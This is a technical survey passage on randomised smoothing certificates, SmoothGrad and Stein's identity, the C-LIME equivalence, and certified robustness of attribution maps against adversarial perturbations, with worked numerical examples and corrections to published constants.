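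The certified radius can still be far smaller than necessary for a particular base model. Cohen and colleagues construct an example on a line, where the base model returns class −1 on an interval around 0 and class 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval of width 1.23, class −1 never wins the vote, so the smoothed model predicts class 1 at every point and no perturbation can change its prediction. At the centre of the interval, however, class 1 has only 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.1. A proof that used the shape of the base model could certify an infinite radius.

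In exchange, the theorem assumes nothing about f. It can be any function from inputs to classes, even one with random behaviour, so the same proof covers any architecture, from a linear classifier to an Inception network. Earlier certified defences had to restrict the network or its training to keep the analysis manageable, which could reduce accuracy. With smoothing, the base model can be as large as the hardware allows. All that matters is how consistently it classifies noisy images, and ordinary supervised training can improve that.

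The guarantee covers only whether the prediction changes, not whether it is correct. If the base model classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a cat image as "dog", the smoothed model predicts "dog" with a large certified radius. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct predictions.

### Turning votes into a certificate

The theorem requires the true vote shares, but sampling gives only estimates. Cohen and colleagues wrote two algorithms that account for this uncertainty, one to predict a class and one to certify it.

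PREDICT runs the base model on n noisy copies and finds the two classes with the most votes. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed model's true prediction is at most α. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and only two classes, PREDICT returns a class if the vote is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34.

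CERTIFY needs more care, because it must choose a class and also put a reliable lower limit on its vote share. Using one sample for both would bias the result, since the class that happened to get lucky would be more likely to be chosen. The algorithm therefore draws two separate samples:

1. Run the base model on a small selection sample, 100 copies in the experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
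2. Run it on a fresh and much larger sample, 100,000 copies in the experiments, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the candidate's true vote share with the Clopper–Pearson method. This finds the lowest share that is still compatible with the count under the binomial distribution, and the true share lies below the limit with probability at most α.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

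The guarantee holds even if the first step picks the wrong candidate. That candidate's true vote share is at most one half, so CERTIFY abstains with probability at least 1 − α.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower limit on its true share is 0.897 at α = 0.001. With σ = 0.5, this gives a certified radius of 0.63, compared with 0.64 if the true share were known to be exactly 0.9. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius drops to about 0.55.

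CERTIFY also simplifies the formula by treating all votes against the candidate as votes for a single rival. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes usually went mostly to one class, so this often reduces the certified radius only slightly, but the reduction is large when those votes are spread across classes. If the top class has a true share of 60% and no other class has more than 10%, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the simplified version gives 0.13. If the top class has 40% and the others still have at most 10% each, the full theorem gives 0.26, but CERTIFY abstains.

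Sampling also sets a ceiling on the radius. Even if all n votes go to the same class, the true share could be slightly below 1, and its lower limit is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. So no image can have a certified radius above 3.81σ, even if the base model returns the same class for every possible input. Using a million noisy copies would raise the ceiling to only 4.35σ. Later work has looked for ways to estimate the votes with less computation.

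The failure probability α applies to the noise draws for each image. At α = 0.001, CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed model's prediction changes. If the lower limit is correct, the guarantee covers all perturbations within the radius at once, so an attacker gains nothing by trying many of them.

An attacker can still make PREDICT abstain. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.6 lies within the certified radius, but in the worst case it reduces the top class's share to 53%. With 100 noisy copies, PREDICT would then nearly always abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that one could instead certify a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a lead of a chosen size.

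### The ImageNet results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet images with added noise, each at a different noise level, and smoothed each one at the level used in its training. On CIFAR-10 they also tried mismatched levels. Certified accuracy fell in both directions, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much. They tested the ImageNet models on 500 images, with α = 0.001. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and the column for radius 0 is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed model:

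| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The paper's appendix attributes the 19% at radius 2 to the model with σ = 1, whose ordinary accuracy is 44%. The paper's summary table lists it with σ = 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 57%, which must be a misprint, because the largest radius that can be certified with σ = 0.5 is 1.9.

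The zeros come from the ceiling of 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Going from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 38%. Later training methods have raised these figures, but the trade-off between noise and accuracy remains.

The improved bound accounts for much of the progress since PixelDP. The differential-privacy bound cannot certify a radius above 0.14 at σ = 0.25, so the same network and votes would have had a certified accuracy of 0 at radius 0.5 instead of 49%.

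On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the strongest competing method, which trains a network so that a mathematical relaxation can prove its robustness. Smoothing with a 110-layer base model had higher certified accuracy at every radius. With the same small architecture as the relaxation method, smoothing still had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, so its advantage does not come only from larger networks. Cohen and colleagues attribute the rest to the relaxation method's training, which constrains a network so strongly that many of its weights become zero. However, the relaxation method's guarantees are certain, while those from smoothing have a failure probability of α.

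The ImageNet percentages have two sources of statistical error. First, some of the certificates may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this, which gives a lower limit of 48%, with 99.9% confidence, for the 49% at radius 0.5. Second, the results depend on which images were tested, which the correction does not cover. With only 500 images, a certified accuracy of 49% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between 49% and 46% at radius 0.5 is too small to show which noise level is better.

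The test set was small because certification was slow. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. The full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would have taken about 64 days per noise level.

Predicting without a certificate was much faster. With 100 copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of the images and classified 65% correctly. Using 1,000 copies cut abstentions to 4% but raised correct answers only to 68%. With 10,000 copies, the figures were 1% and 69%. The smoothed model would therefore have misclassified most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 copies. These rates apply to ordinary test images, not to images that an attacker has altered to cause abstentions.

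### Where the half-space proof stops being practical

The proof is simple because the ratio of two Gaussian densities depends on a single number, the position along δ. Other kinds of randomness lack this property. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, consider an attacker who can alter some of the training examples as well as the test input. To defend against this, they draw a random subset of the training examples, add noise to the features and labels, train a model on the result and use it to classify a noisy copy of the test input. The smoothed prediction is the average over many such runs.

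If each run draws k examples with replacement from a training set of n, the distribution of the noisy data is a mixture of n^k components, one for each possible draw. This makes the density ratio that the Neyman–Pearson argument requires too complicated to work with, except for simple kinds of noise. Every change to the noise or to the attacker's powers would also need a new derivation by hand.

Rose and Oprea therefore go back to divergences, which can be bounded for each source of randomness separately and then combined. The Rényi divergences that Li and colleagues used in 2018 combine easily across independent parts. Another family, the hockey-stick divergences, can produce tight certificates. For two distributions P and Q, a hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of P(S) − e^β Q(S) over all sets S of outcomes, and differential privacy with parameters β and γ requires that this value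 never exceed γ. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore started from a definition precise enough for the exact radius. PixelDP's bound was loose because of the simple formulas they used to choose the noise and combine the scores.

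## The mathematics the two uses share (2019 to 2021)

SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients, while randomised smoothing averages its scores or votes. Papers from 2019 to 2021 connected the two through a classical operation, convolution with a Gaussian. Written as an integral, the smoothed model is

g(x) = ∫ f(t) q(t − x) dt, with q(z) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²)),

where q is the density of the noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, point out that g is the Weierstrass transform of f, which mathematicians have long used to turn rough functions into smooth ones. A certificate depends on the value of g at the input, and a SmoothGrad map depends on its gradient there.

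However, the two uses usually apply the transform to different functions. Most certificates come from smoothing votes, which are 0 or 1, whereas SmoothGrad needs a score with a useful gradient, such as a logit.

### The average gradient is the gradient of the average

Moving the i-th input number by a small step h changes g by the average of f(x + he_i + ε) − f(x + ε), where e_i is the unit vector for that input. Dividing by h and letting h shrink turns the difference inside the average into the partial derivative of f at x + ε. If the limit and the average can change places, the result is

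∇g(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so with enough noisy copies its map is the raw gradient map of the soft-smoothed model.

The exchange is valid if f has a finite Lipschitz constant, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. A network of linear layers and ReLUs meets this condition. It has kinks but no jumps, and a noisy copy of the input has zero probability of falling exactly on a kink. Sarpong and Commey state a looser condition, that f is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial, but this also admits functions with jumps, for which the identity fails.

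The step function is an example. Its smoothed version, Φ(x/σ), has a slope of 0.4/σ at the boundary, or 1.6 at σ = 0.25, but the step function's average gradient is 0 for every input and noise level. For a small step h, the difference f(x + h + ε) − f(x + ε) is nearly always 0, but it equals 1 with a probability proportional to h. After division by h, these rare cases contribute a fixed amount to the average, but taking the gradient before averaging discards them.

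Hard votes behave the same way, because a vote is constant except where it jumps. So SmoothGrad applied to the votes gives a blank map, even where the vote share changes quickly with the input.

The identity also requires a plain average of the gradients. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, and they note that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking absolute values after averaging, to draw the map, does not affect the identity.

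The position of a logarithm makes a similar difference. To attack a smoothed classifier, Salman and colleagues maximise −log E[F(x + ε)], where F is the softmax score of the correct class. Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried to maximise E[−log F(x + ε)], without much success. The gradient of the first expression is −E[∇F]/E[F], which is the SmoothGrad average multiplied by a number. The gradient of the second is −E[∇F/F], so a noisy copy with a score of 0.01 gets 90 times the weight of a copy with a score of 0.9. Maximising the second expression means searching for an adversarial example of the base model that survives noise, which is a different problem from lowering the smoothed score.

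### Stein's identity: a gradient without differentiating the model

For hard votes, the gradient of g has to come from another formula. In the integral for g, the input x appears only inside the Gaussian density, so one can differentiate the density and leave f alone. The gradient of q(t − x) with respect to x is q(t − x)(t − x)/σ². Writing t as x + ε gives Stein's identity:

∇g(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ² = cov(ε, f(x + ε))/σ².

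The second equality holds because the noise has mean zero. Each entry of the gradient measures whether the score tends to be higher on copies where the noise raised that input number. The formula works for any bounded function, even one with jumps. For the step function it gives exp(−x²/(2σ²))/(σ√(2π)), the derivative of Φ(x/σ).

Salman and colleagues write the two identities as one chain, ∇g = E[∇F] = E[εF]/σ², and say that the derivation also holds for hard classifiers. For hard classifiers, ∇g does equal E[εF]/σ², but E[∇F] is zero.

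An attacker can use Stein's identity to estimate the smoothed model's gradient by drawing m noise vectors, multiplying each by the score of its noisy copy of the input, averaging the products and dividing by σ². The estimate is unbiased, needs no backward pass and can be used directly against the hard-smoothed classifier. Salman and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10 and found it quite weak. They suspected that the estimate varies too much from one set of noise vectors to the next.

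A short calculation supports this suspicion. Suppose the input lies exactly on a flat boundary between two classes, where the gradient of the vote share has its maximum length, 0.4/σ. Each term in the estimate is either 0 or ε/σ², with a root-mean-square length of √(d/2)/σ, or about 39/σ for the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. Averaging m terms divides the random error by √m, so the error falls to the length of the gradient only when m reaches about πd, which is 9,700 for CIFAR-10 and 470,000 for images of ImageNet size. Salman and colleagues used at most 128 noise vectors in their attacks.

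Averaging gradients has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It fails for votes, but if the score is nearly linear over the range of the noise, a single gradient is almost exact.

### Averaging as a filter

Most functions of practical interest can be written as sums of waves, and Gaussian averaging acts on each wave separately. For a wave sin(ωx), the noisy value is sin(ωx)cos(ωε) + cos(ωx)sin(ωε). The second term averages to zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely, and the average of cos(ωε) is exp(−σ²ω²/2). So

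E[sin(ω(x + ε))] = exp(−σ²ω²/2) sin(ωx).

Smoothing keeps the wave's frequency and position but reduces its height, and high-frequency waves lose far more height than low-frequency ones. With many inputs, ω is a vector and its squared length replaces ω². A wave loses more than half its height if its wavelength is shorter than about 5.3σ.

Take f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(50x), a straight line with a small ripple of wavelength 0.126. Its derivative is 1 + 2.5 cos(50x), which swings between −1.5 and 3.5. Smoothing leaves the 1 unchanged and multiplies the 2.5 by exp(−(50σ)²/2):

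| σ | Damping factor | Swing of the derivative around 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0.00001 |

At σ = 0.05 the exact averaged derivative stays between 0.89 and 1.11, so it has the right sign everywhere. An estimate from 50 noisy copies has a random error of about 0.25, more than twice the remaining ripple. Reducing that error to 0.11, the size of the ripple, takes about 260 copies.

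The filter also answers the claim by Seo and colleagues that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They found no separate smoothing term in its Taylor series, but the whole series is the smoothing. Carried to all orders, it is

E[M(x + ε)] = M(x) + (σ²/2)ΔM(x) + (1/2)(σ²/2)²Δ²M(x) + …,

where M is the raw gradient and Δ, the Laplacian, adds up the second derivatives over all inputs. On a wave of frequency ω, each Laplacian multiplies by −ω². The series becomes 1 − σ²ω²/2 + (σ²ω²/2)²/2 − …, which is the power series of exp(−σ²ω²/2), the damping factor of the filter.

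Stopping the series early can give a badly wrong factor. In the example at σ = 0.05, the first two terms give −2.1 and the first three give 2.8, although the true factor is 0.044. The sum settles only after about ten terms. These large errors occur when the noise is wide compared with the ripple, which is also when SmoothGrad helps most.

Seo and colleagues thought their formula could not be tested experimentally, because nobody can compute so many high-order derivatives of a network. But SmoothGrad estimates the sum of the series without computing these derivatives. Seo and colleagues may still be right in their conjecture that higher derivatives carry useful information for explanations. SmoothGrad's cleaner maps are weak evidence for it, though, because the higher terms mostly cancel the ripples in the raw gradient.

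### From a limit on the slope to the certified radius

Stein's identity limits how steep a smoothed score g can be, for any network. Let f take values between 0 and 1, and let u be a direction of length 1. The slope of g along u is E[f(x + ε)(u·ε)]/σ². Since f is at most 1, this slope cannot exceed E|u·ε|/σ², which equals √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. Salman and colleagues prove this bound as the first of two lemmas.

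The constant can be halved. Subtracting 1/2 from f leaves the covariance in Stein's identity unchanged, and the shifted function takes values between −1/2 and 1/2. The same argument then gives 0.40/σ, which the step function attains at its boundary.

Even the smaller constant wastes information, because a score close to 0 or 1 cannot be as steep as one near 1/2. The second lemma takes this into account: Φ⁻¹(g(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Write p for g(x) and φ for the standard normal density. The proof has four steps:

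1. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(g) along u is the slope of g divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). It is therefore enough to show that the slope of g is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
2. By Stein's identity, the slope of g is E[f(x + ε)Z]/σ, where Z = u·ε/σ is a standard normal variable.
3. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and average p, the one that makes this expression largest equals 1 where Z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p) and 0 elsewhere. Any other function puts some of its weight on smaller values of Z, and moving that weight to larger values raises the average.
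4. For this function, the average of f times Z is exactly φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The extreme function is a half-space, as in Cohen and colleagues' proof. Their certified radius follows in a few lines. Suppose the top class has smoothed score p_A and the runner-up has p_B. A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the first by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of the second by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, and it cannot close before ‖δ‖ reaches

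R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For two classes and σ = 0.5, the lemmas give these radii:

| Score of the top class | First lemma as published | First lemma with the halved constant | Second lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.16 |

Salman and colleagues say that the two lemmas agree when the scores are close together, but this is true only if the first lemma's constant is halved. They also note that the first lemma's radius has a maximum (0.31 at σ = 0.5 with their constant), while the second's grows without limit as the top score approaches 1.

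The proof requires only values between 0 and 1, so it covers averaged softmax scores as well as votes. Kaur and colleagues write out the version for softmax scores. The Clopper–Pearson confidence limit assumes a binomial distribution, which an average of scores does not follow, so they suggest Hoeffding-type limits, which hold for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1.

The lemma also implies that when SmoothGrad averages the gradients of a softmax score, its map can't be longer than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where p is the smoothed score. At σ = 0.25, the maximum length is 1.6 when p = 0.5, 0.70 when p = 0.9 and 0.11 when p = 0.99. Small entries in the map of a very confident prediction may therefore reflect the confidence and give little information about which pixels matter. The limit doesn't apply to maps based on logits, because logits have no upper bound.

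### Fitting a straight line gives the same explanation

Some explanation methods, such as LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), don't use gradients. LIME runs the model on perturbed copies of an input, fits a simple model to the outputs and uses the fitted weights as the explanation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study C-LIME, a version for continuous inputs, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME perturbs the input with Gaussian noise and fits an ordinary linear model. Unlike LIME, it does not sort feature values into bins, weight the copies by their distance from the input or penalise complicated fits.

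Their theorem concerns noisy copies a with the distribution N(x, Σ), where Σ can be any invertible covariance matrix. In expectation, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both return

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

SmoothGrad estimates the average gradient E[∇f(a)], which satisfies the general form of Stein's identity, cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)]. C-LIME fits the weights w and intercept b that minimise the average of (w·a + b − f(a))². Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x. Substituting this into the corresponding condition for w gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), so w also equals E[∇f(a)]. With the usual noise, Σ = σ²I, the weight of each feature is its covariance with the output, divided by σ².

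The rippled line has a raw derivative of 3.5 at x = 0. With σ = 0.05, the best-fitting straight line has slope 1.11, which exactly equals the averaged derivative at that point.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for every function, but it needs the same condition as exchanging the gradient and the average. SmoothGrad gives zero on hard votes, whereas C-LIME's expected weight for the step function at σ = 0.25 is 1.6 at the boundary, which is the slope of the smoothed model there. C-LIME applied to a classifier's votes can therefore explain the hard-smoothed model that Cohen and colleagues certify, but SmoothGrad cannot.

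Adding a penalty of λ times the squared length of w changes the solution to (Σ + λI)⁻¹cov(a, f(a)). With equal noise on every input, the penalty multiplies all the weights by σ²/(σ² + λ) and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The two methods can need very different numbers of noisy copies. Suppose the estimate should lie within a distance r of its expected value, except with probability α. If the gradient of f never has a length above M, SmoothGrad needs at most

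n = C(M/r)² ln(d/α)

copies, where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For C-LIME and a function with values between −1 and 1, the bound is

n = C d ln(d/α)/m², where m is the smallest of rσ², rσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ².

The extra factor d matters for images. A linear fit with fewer copies than unknowns has no unique solution, so C-LIME would need at least 150,529 runs of the model on a 224 by 224 colour image, while SmoothGrad typically uses 50 gradients.

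The C-LIME bound depends on the length of x because its proof analyses a fit without an intercept, whereas the equivalence theorem uses a fit with one. For the constant function f = 1 at x = 1 and σ = 0.25, the fit with an intercept has the correct slope of 0, while the best line through the origin has slope 0.94. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how many copies the equivalence needs.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small networks with two hidden layers of ten smooth units each. They used three datasets. One had 1,000 simulated points in two dimensions, another had 15 financial measures for 10,503 Polish companies, some of which went bankrupt, and the third had 11 features of 12,330 online shopping sessions. With σ = 1, the average distance between the two explanations fell as the number of copies grew, and about 100 copies were enough for close agreement on all three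 datasets. On the bankruptcy data, agreement needed fewer copies when the noise was smaller and more copies when the network was less accurate.

They also compared each test point's explanation with those of ten neighbours about 0.1 away in each feature. The largest difference shrank towards zero as they used more copies, and SmoothGrad settled faster than C-LIME, at around 200 copies. These tests confirm the algebra in a setting where averaging is easy, but they do not show that 100 copies would be enough for a deep network on images.

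### How fast the averaged gradient can change

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the explanation can change between nearby inputs. They claim that if the gradient of f has length at most M everywhere, the SmoothGrad map has a Lipschitz constant of M/(2σ). By the equivalence, the same would hold for C-LIME. The limit does not depend on the number of inputs, and it becomes stricter as the noise grows.

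The constant is too small. The following check is an original calculation, not a result from the paper. Take f(x) = M|x|, whose gradient is −M to the left of zero and M to the right. The average gradient at x is

M(2Φ(x/σ) − 1),

and its slope at zero is √(2/π)·M/σ, or about 0.80M/σ, while the theorem allows only 0.50M/σ. With M = 1 and σ = 1, for example, the average gradients at −0.5 and 0.5 are −0.38 and 0.38. They differ by 0.77 over a distance of 1, where the theorem permits a difference of 0.5.

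The error is in the step that compares the noise around two inputs. For densities p and q, the proof treats ∫|p − q| as the total variation distance, but that distance is half the integral. The proof then applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Restoring the factor of 2 gives a valid constant of M/σ.

Stein's identity gives the best possible constant. For unit directions u and v, the v-component of the average gradient changes along u at the rate E[(v·∇f(x + ε))(u·ε)]/σ². Because |v·∇f| is at most M, this rate is at most M·E|u·ε|/σ² = √(2/π)·M/σ. The function M|x| reaches this limit, so no smaller constant holds for all functions with gradients up to M. The correct limit is about 60% higher than the published one, but it depends on M and σ in the same way and is still independent of dimension.

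### Smoothed gradients that people can recognise

If smoothing makes a classifier robust and its gradient steadier, the gradient might also look more meaningful to people. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect in adversarially trained networks. Changing an image along the gradient of a class score makes it resemble that class, whereas with an ordinary network the image only becomes grainier. Kaur and colleagues tested whether smoothed classifiers also have this property, which they call perceptually aligned gradients.

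They smoothed a ResNet-50 for ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and chose a target class for each starting image. They took 300 steps to raise the average logit of the target class, keeping the image within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the starting image. Each step used the average of 20 logit gradients at noisy copies of the current image, which is SmoothGrad's formula. The altered images took on recognisable features of the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. Changes of this size are far outside the certified radii of 0.5 to 3 on ImageNet, so this result does not follow from the certificates.

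In another test, they started from random images with roughly the colours and correlations of a class. The results often looked like members of the class but lacked coherence. For instance, a synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

At a high noise level σ, the procedure tended to produce a single instance of the target, while at low σ it scattered the target's features across the image. This is consistent with the filter, which removes more fine variation as σ grows. The number of noisy copies mattered less. Using more than 20 made little visible difference, and even a single copy gave only slightly less developed images, such as a terrier with fewer ears.

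Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not ask other people to rate them. Their experiments also don't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training on noisy images. All the smoothed networks they showed had base models trained on noisy images, while the unsmoothed network used for comparison was trained ordinarily. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that training on noise makes gradient maps cleaner even without averaging. Separating the two effects would require testing an ordinary network with averaging and a noise-trained network without it.

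## Guarantees for the explanation itself (2019 to 2025)

An attacker can target an attribution map in much the same way as a prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that a tiny change to an image can move the highlighted pixels elsewhere without changing the predicted class. In their medical example, a network correctly classifies two indistinguishable tissue images as malignant, but the two maps highlight different regions. A doctor who used the map to choose a biopsy site would be misled. From 2019, researchers responded to such attacks by extending the certificate for votes to attribution maps.

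### Changing the map but not the prediction

The attacker looks for a perturbation that changes the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single input number, must also stay within a small limit.

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote three versions of the attack. One lowers the scores of the k pixels that originally scored highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and the third raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. Each takes 300 small gradient steps and keeps the image whose map changed most without a change of class. The steps need the gradient of a gradient, which is zero inside every linear piece of a ReLU network. The attack therefore computes the steps on a copy of the network that replaces the ReLUs with softplus units, a smooth approximation, and the resulting images also work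 against the original network.

An attacker can even choose the new map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took a photograph of a dog and gave it the attribution map of a cat photograph. They minimised

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation method and γ sets how strongly the attack must preserve the network's output. After a few thousand steps, the altered photograph still looked like the original dog, but its map closely matched the cat's. They repeated this with random pairs of ImageNet images on the network VGG-16, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output scores was around 0.001. In another example, the new map spelled out a sentence announcing that the explanation was manipulated.

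Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the surface on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output.

Smoothing reduces the bending. Applying SmoothGrad to a manipulated image and increasing the noise level brought back the original map. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus units only when computing the explanation had a similar effect, and it takes one backward pass instead of SmoothGrad's usual 10 to 50. For a network with a single ReLU layer, this replacement provably gives exactly the average gradient under a bell-shaped noise distribution close to a Gaussian. Both methods also resisted attacks aimed directly at the smoothed map better than the unsmoothed methods did. However, the tests covered only particular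 attacks, and a stronger one might succeed.

Making a network's predictions robust to attack does not make its explanation maps robust. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the maps of two small networks for handwritten digits and measured what share of the top quarter of pixels stayed in that group. The average was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for one trained to classify adversarial examples correctly.

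### Bounding how far each pixel can move

The top-K overlap is the number of pixels that rank among the K highest both before and after an attack. Levine and colleagues chose to guarantee this overlap because people usually look at which pixels rank highest rather than at their absolute scores.

Their proof uses the second lemma of Salman and colleagues, which they found independently, and applies it to one entry of the map instead of a class score. The entries must first lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length ρ can therefore change an entry with average s only to a value between

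Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ρ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ρ/σ).

In the worst case, one entry falls while another rises. Pixel i is certain to stay at least level with pixel j if

Φ⁻¹(s_i) − Φ⁻¹(s_j) ≥ 2ρ/σ.

The overlap is at least i pixels if the pixel at rank 2K − i + 1 cannot overtake the pixel at rank i. If the overlap fell below i, at least K − i + 1 pixels from outside the original top K would have to enter the new top K. At least one of them would have started at rank 2K − i + 1 or further down, and it would have to overtake one of the original top i pixels, which the condition rules out.

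The published theorem compares rank i with rank 2K − i, but its proof requires only the slightly less strict comparison with rank 2K − i + 1. For i = K, the published version compares a pixel with itself, so it can never certify a complete overlap. Using rank 2K − i + 1 removes this limit.

### Why plain SmoothGrad fails, and the sparsified repair

Levine and colleagues took the absolute values of each noisy gradient's entries and divided them by the largest one to bring them into the required range. Averaging these scaled maps gave guarantees too weak to be useful, for two reasons.

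One reason is sampling error. The proof needs the true averages of all n entries at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, q noisy copies determine every entry to within

c = √(ln(2n/(1 − p))/(2q))

with probability at least p. For the usual 50 copies, p = 0.95 and an ImageNet image with 150,528 entries, c is 0.395. Two entries would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 before anything could be certified. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031, but the guarantees were still poor.

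The remaining problem is probably the scaling. A few gradient entries are far larger than the rest, so dividing by the largest pushes nearly all the others towards 0 and makes the differences between them smaller than the sampling error. Squaring the gradients makes the imbalance worse. The largest certificate for squared gradients was 0.00023, where 1 would mean complete overlap.

Sparsified SmoothGrad discards the sizes of the entries in each noisy map. It sets the largest fraction τ of them to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the maps. The average for a pixel is the share of noisy copies where it ranks in the top fraction τ, so the method is hard smoothing applied to an explanation. A relaxed version sets only the top 1% of entries to 1, scales the rest of the top fraction τ, and sets all other entries to 0. Its guarantees were nearly as good as those of the fully sparsified version,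 but they almost vanished without the clipping at the top.

### A top-3 certificate worked by hand

Suppose an image has six pixels, and each noisy map marks its top three. The shares must then add up to 3. With σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, each Φ⁻¹ value can move by 0.25:

| Pixel | Share of noisy maps with the pixel in the top 3 | Φ⁻¹ of the share | Lowest share after an attack | Highest share after an attack |
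|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.20 | −0.84 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| F | 0.10 | −1.28 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A complete overlap requires C, at rank 3, to stay ahead of D, at rank 4. Their Φ⁻¹ values differ by 0.38, less than the required 2ρ/σ = 0.5, and the table shows that D could overtake C. An overlap of two requires B, at rank 2, to stay ahead of E, at rank 5. Their Φ⁻¹ values differ by 1.68, so at least two of the top three pixels are certain to remain in the top three. For perturbations up to 0.075, D cannot overtake C either, so all three are certain to remain.

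These figures assume the shares are known exactly. With only 50 noisy copies and p = 0.95, c is 0.23 even for six pixels. B's share could then be as low as 0.57 and E's as high as 0.43, and the certified overlap drops from two pixels to one.

### What the sparsified maps could guarantee

Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 ImageNet images using a ResNet-50 network, with K equal to 20% of the entries. They reported the overlap guaranteed for at least 60% of the images. The sparsified maps had useful guarantees, while the scaled maps had almost none.

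However, the perturbations in this test were extremely small. A length of ρ = 0.03 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by about 8 brightness steps. The attacks that started this research can change every value by up to 8 steps. For an image with 150,528 values, this gives a length of up to 12, about 400 times as much.

The method also allows a guarantee for a single pixel, based on its median rank over the noisy copies. Suppose each noisy map marks its top K/2 entries. A pixel whose median rank is K/2 or better is marked in at least half the copies. The shares of copies in which each pixel is marked add up to K/2 over all pixels, so fewer than K pixels can be marked in more than half the copies. A pixel with a median rank of K/2 or better therefore stays within the top K when there are many copies and the perturbation is much shorter than σ.

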